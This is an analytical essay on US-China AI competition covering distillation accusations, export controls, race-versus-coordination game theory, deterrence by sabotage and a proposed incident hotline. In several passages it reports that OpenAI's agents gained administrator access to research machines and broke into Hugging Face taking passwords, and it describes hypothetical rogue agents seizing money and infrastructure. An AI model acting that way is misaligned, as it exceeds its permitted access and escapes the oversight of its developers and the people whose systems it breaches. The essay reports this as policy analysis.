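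The American government made its fullest case on 8 September, in an advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. The agencies accused six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Z.ai allegedly copied the reasoning of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and StepFun allegedly spread its requests over a pool of employees' accounts. The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading, because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

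The advisory says the Chinese government was "likely" aware of all this. SecureWorld notes that the advisory gives no direct evidence that Beijing directed the copying.

OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained K3 on OpenAI's answers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

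### China's reply and the independent evidence

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and Moonshot told AFP that it wouldn't comment. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. It also said that distillation is a neutral technique used by companies everywhere, including American ones, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry's defense of distillation weakens its denial a little, because it doesn't address whether these companies used false accounts.

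The charge of double standards has some merit. American developers distil their own models, and authors and news organisations are suing several of them for training on copyrighted work without permission. In July Beijing also accused American companies of training on the output of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Using someone's published model is different from using false accounts to enter a service that bars you, but the law on distillation is unsettled. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance quoted in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) thinks this uncertainty is why American companies have lobbied the government instead of suing.

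There is good independent evidence of the practice. CNAS found that the biggest seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping sites had made over 50,000 sales, though many of the customers are ordinary programmers. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 on copying leading models' reasoning and avoiding detection, many by researchers with ties to the military. These papers don't show what any of the six companies did. The best evidence for that is in account records belonging to the American companies, which compete with the firms they accuse. Still, several American developers have separately described similar campaigns, and it would be surprising if all of them were wrong.

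How much the copying helped is far less certain. Interconnects judges that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect, while the larger campaigns could have improved a model meaningfully. CNAS, which takes the threat more seriously, acknowledges that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, and would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models are better at coding than at abstract puzzles, a pattern that distillation would produce, but so would a company's greater focus on coding.

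In April the White House wrote that distilled models don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) disagrees in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the hacking abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Either way, the American agencies claim more than the public evidence supports when they use the word "core".

### American defences

In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property and raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry replied by promising "all necessary measures". Chinese officials have discussed putting American AI companies on a restricted list, though this would have little effect on Anthropic, which doesn't operate in China.

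Export controls don't currently stop distillation, because the Commerce Department doesn't treat answers from a hosted model as a controlled item. CNAS wants the president to use emergency economic powers to bar American companies from serving named distillers, starting with the resellers. That would close the legal gap, but a banned company can use a subsidiary or a reseller under a new name. OpenAI and Google have supplied Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited in Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba in June over suspected distillation.

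American companies are divided as well. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter asking the government not to restrict distillation broadly. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone and Meta publishes open models, so they have less to lose from copying than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Developers can act without new laws by checking customers' identities, limiting each customer's use, and sharing information about suspicious accounts with other companies. CNAS warns that developers hesitate to share this information because of competition and privacy law, and asks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to clarify what is allowed.

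The agencies' most controversial suggestion is that developers should secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers, so that they don't notice and switch accounts. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 distillers and 999 innocent customers. More than 90% of the people getting worse answers would be innocent, and they wouldn't know to complain. A developer could reasonably use such a detector to decide whom to investigate, but it would need much stronger evidence before degrading anyone's service.

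Protecting a model's weights is a separate task, and it is easier in one way because weights are much larger than answers. If the weights fill 1,000 gigabytes and an alarm catches anyone who sends out more than one unexplained gigabyte a day, a thief on the network would need almost three years to copy them undetected. The alarm wouldn't stop an employee with a portable drive, so the developer has to limit who can copy the file. The developer must also be able to trust the computers that run the alarm. In July, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to some of its research machines, and a foreign intelligence service with a similar model might do the same.

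### China's plans to protect its own models

Beijing now worries about theft of its own AI technology too. Over about a month last summer, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai and others to discuss limiting foreign access to China's best models. Officials also discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, according to Reuters' sources in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*.

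On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The draft covers weights and source code for models trained on "important data" and containing at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), or ranking among the world's top ten (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*). Companies had to start registering such exports immediately, while the ministry took comments for a month (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

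The draft exempts open-source technology already in the public domain and promises simpler procedures for other open-source exports. It would therefore do little to keep Americans from studying the models Chinese companies publish. It would matter more if a company built a model that Beijing didn't want published. In that case, most of ChinaTalk's staff expected a limited release starting with ministries and large companies, but one thought the state would more likely keep the model to itself.

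### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union used most of these routes to copy the American atomic bomb. It had run a small project since 1943 and had spies reporting from inside the American one. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, to build a bomb as fast as possible.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Americans also helped by publishing a general history of their project, which the Soviet Union quickly translated. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, closely followed the American design.

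The spying saved time, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build an industry. Hundreds of thousands of people, many of them prisoners, worked on the mines and factories, and the first plutonium production reactor started only in June 1948. The historian David Holloway judged that without espionage the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, after six or seven years of work instead of four.

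The comparison with a bomb design works fairly well for stolen training methods. Both help a rival avoid mistakes, but the rival still has to do the slow part, which for AI is getting chips and training the model.

The comparison with nuclear espionage fails for stolen weights. Klaus Fuchs could pass on a drawing of a bomb but not the plutonium, and each further bomb needed more of it. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and can copy it for almost nothing, though chips limit how many copies can run at once. Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of another, also has no nuclear equivalent.

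The leader also has an advantage because AI models become outdated faster than nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union changed the balance of power in 1949 with a bomb built to a four-year-old design, but a model four years behind would be nearly useless against current ones. A model one year behind can still do a lot of harm to anyone who hasn't fixed the security flaws in their software.

### Whether restriction delays copying or spurs it

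Limiting access should delay distillation, since a rival can't collect answers from a model it can't use. In April, Founder Park wrote that if companies stopped offering their best models to the public, trailing laboratories would struggle even to learn how those models solve problems. The September advisory gives this view some support. SecureWorld's summary lists many of the models that the six companies allegedly copied. The list includes Fable 5 but not Mythos, though it is incomplete.

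The delay for hacking may be shorter than one would hope. Anthropic says some of Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from general improvement, not deliberate training. Z.ai similarly says that GLM-5.3, announced in August, started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains came from more reinforcement learning and artificial practice tasks. On one test of finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic warned in September that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, Ruberry reported. The test covered only finding flaws, and Chinese models have tended to trail further at building attacks. But if a rival can reach these skills by improving a good coding model, withholding Mythos while selling it Fable through resellers won't hold it back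 for long.

People in China responded to Mythos by calling for a Chinese equivalent, partly because of what the model could do and partly because they couldn't have it. It's hard to separate the two reasons. The Soviet case suggests that the demonstration matters more than the refusal, since Stalin would have wanted a bomb after Hiroshima whatever the Americans had offered to share. China's own bomb is a better example for the view that refusal spurs a rival. Chinese engineers called the project 596, after June 1959, the month Moscow refused to give them a sample weapon, and they tested a bomb in October 1964. The refusal became a source of pride, but the engineers might have finished sooner with a sample to study.

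Some of the evidence that American restrictions spur rival development is only a matter of timing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, but it must have trained most or all of the model before then. A commercial effect is more believable. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* points out that American restrictions make open models more attractive, and that paying customers help Chinese companies afford their next model.

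Restricting a model probably delays copying, most likely by months rather than years. It also gives rivals more reason to build their own, but much of that motive would exist anyway, because a rival that has seen what a model can do will want one whether or not it can rent the original. A government can weaken the motive by promptly publishing the model's fixes for open-source software, so that Chinese hospitals and banks benefit too. Restriction helps least when a government announces a frightening new ability, denies it to everyone abroad and guards the weights poorly, because rivals then have both a strong motive and an opportunity to steal them.

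## Choosing between racing and coordinating

If keeping a model from a rival gains only a few months, a government has to decide how to use them. It can try to extend its lead or try to agree with the rival that both will slow down. In September 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies called for a slower pace. President Trump refused, but he agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to set up a channel for AI incidents.

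### Two games

Game theory offers two simple models of this choice. In both, two countries decide at the same time whether to race or hold back. The numbers show how much each outcome is worth to one of the countries.

| Outcome for your country | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| You race and the rival holds back | 5 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| You hold back and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

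In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing gets you 5 instead of 4, and if the rival races, racing gets you 2 instead of 0. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both could have had 4 by holding back.

In the assurance game, winning the race alone is worth less than joint restraint, perhaps because the winner might lose control of a system it built in a hurry. A government's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the chance that the rival holds back is *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* on average, and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + *q*. Restraint is at least as good as racing when *q* is two-thirds or more.

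That threshold depends on the payoffs. If a country that held back alone could quickly notice its rival racing and catch up, holding back alone might be worth 1 instead of 0, and a 50% chance of the rival's restraint would be enough. If holding back alone were still worth 0 but racing alone were worth 3.5, the chance would have to be 80%. If racing alone were worth more than 4, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

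Even then, countries may hold back if they face the same choice repeatedly. With the payoffs in the table, a country that cheats gains 1 in that round but loses 2 in every later round, once its rival starts racing too. Cheating therefore leaves a country worse off unless it cares very little about the future. But this works only if each side can see the other cheat and there are later rounds, which anyone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will dominate for good doesn't expect.

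### What leaders seem to believe

Trump talks like someone in a prisoner's dilemma. After the Washington summit in September, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its work to others, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November he said "Whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins", though he also said that the United States and China could work on safeguards together (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

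Xi sounds more cautious. In a July speech he called for AI to stay under human control, but he also criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, a veiled reference to American limits on chip exports. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint (2026), Chinese officials and engineers were mainly concerned with catching up, and some engineers thought a threat to humanity was still remote. Zilan Qian suggested to the Journal that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced.

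Simple game-theory models leave out that one country is ahead. If the United States and China slowed down equally, China would remain second, so joint restraint is probably worth less to Beijing than to Washington. Yet Washington doesn't want it either, at least under Trump. Both governments may also see more danger than they admit, since a government that wants the other side to slow down has little reason to sound eager for joint restraint.

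If even one side believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, the other side's beliefs hardly matter. A Chinese official who would prefer joint restraint still has to estimate how likely the United States is to hold back, and judging by Trump's statements, the chance is well below two-thirds.

### A model of a reckless race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman asked how much safety competing teams would give up to win. In their model, each team has a random level of skill, *x*, between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *x* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

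A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

With *n* teams, the level of safety depends on what they know:

- If no team knows anyone's skill, even its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*).
- If each team knows only its own skill, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*ne* − *e* + 1).
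- If everyone's skill is public, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up.

Whenever a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses full safety. The last formula follows from the runner-up's choice of whether to overtake. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up has to be less safe by more than Δ. It benefits only if winning at safety *s* − Δ is better for it than the leader's victory, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/*e* without tempting the runner-up to overtake.

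For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Conditions | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot (μ = 2), full enmity (*e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters less (μ = 1), full enmity (*e* = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill matters less (μ = 1), half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information can raise the danger. A team that doesn't know where it stands takes moderate care, but one that knows the race is close cuts safety to stay in front. The bottom row shows a partial exception. When enmity is mild, making everything public is safer than letting each team know only its own skill, because a team with a clear lead can be careful without falling behind.

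Despite this result, governments still have reason to estimate how far behind their rivals are. Teams without information in the model assume that their rivals are average, but real officials often assume the worst, as Americans did about Soviet missiles in the 1950s. The result also concerns information about skill, whereas a rival mostly learns from an alert about an escaped agent how careful the developer was, which the model doesn't cover.

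Some of the other assumptions are doubtful too. The model assumes the race ends when one team finishes, but no release in 2026 ended the competition. It also assumes that safety only slows teams down, whereas in June a dispute over safeguards took Anthropic's best models offline for 18 days. Finally, it assumes that every team agrees on how likely a disaster is. If Chinese engineers think the danger is remote and American ones don't, the Chinese teams would cut safety more than the model predicts.

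The most robust conclusion is that the same lead allows more safety when enmity is lower, meaning that each side is less afraid of the other's victory. A government that widens its lead with measures its rival sees as hostile may therefore lose some of the safety it hoped to gain.

### The dispute over pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which Anthropic's chief executive published on 12 September, calls for the leader to use its lead to work on safety, much as in the model's public case. It argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Amodei had two main reasons: AI was starting to help build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

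Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would get the same access to a company's systems as its employees. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, with governments involved where necessary. Finally, the coordination would extend to authoritarian governments, which he admitted would be much harder.

Until that last step, Amodei wrote, American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead, because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep that lead as large as possible, with continued limits on chip exports.

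If American progress slows to a fraction *f* of its usual speed and China continues at full speed, the slowdown can last *L*/(1 − *f*) months before an American lead of *L* months is gone.

| American speed, compared with usual | Until a 7-month lead is gone | Until a 12-month lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 35 months | 60 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 24 months |
| Complete stop | 7 months | 12 months |

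A seven-month lead is close to most published estimates. Trump says the lead is at least a year, which would leave more room to slow down. The United States could also slow down for longer than the table suggests, because Chinese companies learn partly from American models and would probably slow down somewhat too. Once the lead is gone, however, the United States would have to race at full speed again unless it had an agreement with China.

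Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and also promised to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would delay misuse by outsiders, but it would do little about agents escaping during internal tests, and foreign governments would know even less about what American companies had built.

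Critics in the United States attacked the plan for several reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the leading company set everyone's pace while it prepared to go public. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination, which also depends on factories, energy and alliances.

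Another, more practical problem is that, as Qian found, people in Washington can't say how large a lead would be enough. Officials can therefore always put off slowing down until the lead grows. Congress or the White House could address this by setting in advance the measured lead at which a slowdown would begin and the one at which it would end.

Trump rejected the slowdown (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In late November Amodei turned to Congress, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for a law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of them: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing.

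### Beijing's answer and the Baruch Plan

China's government saw the September proposal as an attempt to keep China behind. On 14 September, a China Daily editorial called it "self-serving" and compared it to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the American executives of fearmongering.

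The complaint is partly fair, since Amodei asked for a slower pace and a larger American lead in the same essay. A Chinese official who accepted the plan would be agreeing to stay behind, and would have to trust the United States not to exploit its lead.

But Beijing doesn't dismiss the danger itself. On the same day as the editorial, a Chinese standards body released an updated safety framework that warned of a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", one of Amodei's two concerns. The editorial also said the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. In July, Z.ai's Jie Tang had told employees that the company would work for two years on AI that improves itself and spend billions of dollars on safety.

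The Soviet Union made a similar complaint in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, with inspections and with punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and the controls set up afterwards. A UN commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it was never adopted.

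The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb and might not have accepted any version of the Baruch Plan. Amodei's proposal that the democracies keep their lead and negotiate later has the same weakness as Baruch's, because it asks the other side to take the first risk. An agreement that started with small, simultaneous steps by both sides would have a better chance, though it would achieve less at first.

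### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that voluntary pauses by companies can change the rivalry between states. They argue that fear of sabotage can restrain states instead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares to attack because the other could still strike back. They believe MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' situation. Their argument depends on four premises.

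A state has reason to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence whether the bid succeeds or fails, because the rival could dominate other states if it controls the system and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Bauschard's objection to Amodei also applies here. If AI gives its owner an advantage that grows over many years and is never suddenly decisive, there may be no moment when an attack on the project is clearly justified.

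The rival also has to see the project in time. Jason Ross Arnold objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could miss a breakthrough, or misread harmless work as a dangerous project and attack it. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that such a project would need huge data centres and many employees, which are hard to hide from a determined intelligence service. They are probably right about the data centres, but their argument is weaker for what runs inside them. Anthropic, for example, had Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it.

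Sabotage also has to work, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be relatively easy, with options from covert interference with a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that it might only delay a project, whereas the effects of a nuclear strike are certain. A developer with a spare copy of its weights could start again elsewhere. The best reply to this objection is that a state can take stronger measures if milder ones fail, but the stronger measures are also the most likely to start a war.

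Lastly, the threat has to be believable without making war more likely. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state threatens to strike a project that hasn't attacked anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement needs care, and want states to explain their escalation steps to one another, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

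All of these premises have to hold, and the chance of that is lower than the chance of any one of them holding. Suppose a rival has a 70% chance of noticing a secret project in time, sabotage has a 60% chance of working, and there is a 50% chance that the rival's leaders would dare to order it. The chance that sabotage stops the project is then only 21%. A state would still go ahead unless the loss from being stopped was nearly four times the gain from success. The threat is therefore more likely to deter an open crash programme than a secret one.

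Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rival projects. A loose AI agent would make this arrangement more dangerous. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese AI laboratory in July instead of Hugging Face, taken passwords and gained control of its research machines, the intrusion would have looked just like the early stages of sabotage. Nobody in Washington could have explained it for days, because OpenAI itself didn't know. The more seriously governments take MAIM, the more they need a way to tell each other about such accidents.

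### What the two governments have agreed

On 20 September, days before Xi's state visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He kept chip controls out of the talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. This made agreement easier, since neither government had to concede anything on chips to get a warning system.

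By the end of the visit, the two governments had agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House described the same results but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It also said both leaders had agreed on the new term. Beijing said only that it respects the American wording (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The governments also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

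Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who already run the trade talks, lead the AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said they held a first session in September (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Bessent said later sessions could cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists or criminals (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Their frequent meetings can keep the dialogue going, but a fight over tariffs could interrupt it because the same officials handle trade.

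On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened controls on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China threatened countermeasures, but Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

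The clearest result from Shenzhen concerns weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent didn't define "major" or "involved", so an officer who approves whatever the computer suggests might count. Neither country can easily check how the other makes military decisions.

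Neither government has agreed to build AI more slowly, and the talks have hardly changed the chance that either side in the assurance game will hold back. The talks could still make racing less dangerous by reducing the risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack.

### Whether anyone would answer the phone

On 17 November it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash.

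Hotlines have worked before. Washington and Moscow set one up after the Cuban missile crisis and used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. The American record with China is much worse. The two countries have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and a military one since 2008. China did not answer American calls after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* adds that calls on the military line require 48 hours' notice. The July intrusion into Hugging Face, which AI models carried out, took about that long.

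China also tends to suspend contact as a protest. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China broke off several military, police and climate dialogues, as a veteran American diplomat recalls in ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*. Beijing may see answering the phone during a dispute as accepting what the other side has done. An AI channel would be most useful in the kind of crisis in which China has previously stopped talking.

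Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, suggest learning from the U.S. and Chinese militaries' talks on safety at sea. They found that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. This finding supports a channel between technical staff who deal with minor incidents every month. The staff would know each other before a crisis, and a government could let them keep working while its politicians refused to talk to the other side.

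Lawfare describes two cases in which such a line would matter. In one, an American military AI does something nobody intended, and the United States wants to tell the Chinese military. In the other, China learns that a civilian laboratory in a third country has an AI that is gathering money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The second case is easier because neither government has to admit a mistake.

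### What rivals could tell each other

| What they could share | How it would help | Why a government might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs, such as an agent contacting outside machines or a missing copy of a model's weights | The other side can check its logs and strengthen its defences | It would be admitting a failure and telling rival spies where to look |
| Technical markers, such as server addresses, account names and the fingerprints of files | Defenders can find the system and block it | The markers may reveal what its own spies and monitors can see |
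| An assurance that nobody ordered an attack | The other side can put off retaliating | The rival may not believe it, and may demand compensation |

Warning signs are easier to share if both sides describe them in the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology has presented its indicators for loss of control to audiences in Shanghai and Beijing, according to its *Ahead of Beijing*. Technical markers are often the most useful, and they needn't reveal how to build a model. For example, a file's fingerprint is a short code that lets someone recognise the file without already having a copy. But criminals who learn which network addresses defenders are blocking can switch to others.

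An assurance is the hardest of these to make convincing, because a government that had ordered an attack would give the same one. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it's unclear how either government would show that it wasn't attacking.

A denial is much more convincing when it comes with practical help, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that an intrusion is a deliberate American attack. They expect the United States to call and deny it 80% of the time if it was an accident, and 40% of the time if it was an attack. A call would then lower their estimate of the chance of an attack to about 18% (0.12/0.68). If the call also included markers that let China stop the intrusion, and they expected Washington to provide these in 60% of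 accidents but only 5% of attacks, their estimate would fall to about 3% (0.015/0.435).

With the same numbers, if no call comes, the chance of an attack rises from 30% to 56% (0.18/0.32). This is worrying because a government may stay silent only because the developer hasn't noticed anything. Governments should therefore be able to use the channel to say that an intrusion may have come from their country and that investigators are checking. They should also be able to ask each other about an intrusion without making an accusation.

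Any of these messages could be a trick to make a rival disconnect important networks or reveal how it responds to an emergency. Officials can reduce this risk by taking easy steps, such as searching their logs for a marker, before disruptive ones. A call like this in the first hour could have been useful to RAND's players, who wanted China's help against a rogue AI but prepared for war if China was behind the attack.

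### Coordination with allies

Allies can share such information more easily because they already have secure lines and staff with the necessary clearance. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning in June. The alliance could pass technical markers to its members within hours. But it can't provide a message that Beijing will believe, which is what matters most in a confrontation with China.

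Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach further than any agreement among allies. But it will need the support of governments that disagree about almost everything in it, which usually leads to vague wording. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The compact's disclosure section looks the most achievable. If the G20 agreed on a standard form for reporting incidents, Washington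 and Beijing could use it for their own channel, which still has no public definition of what to report.
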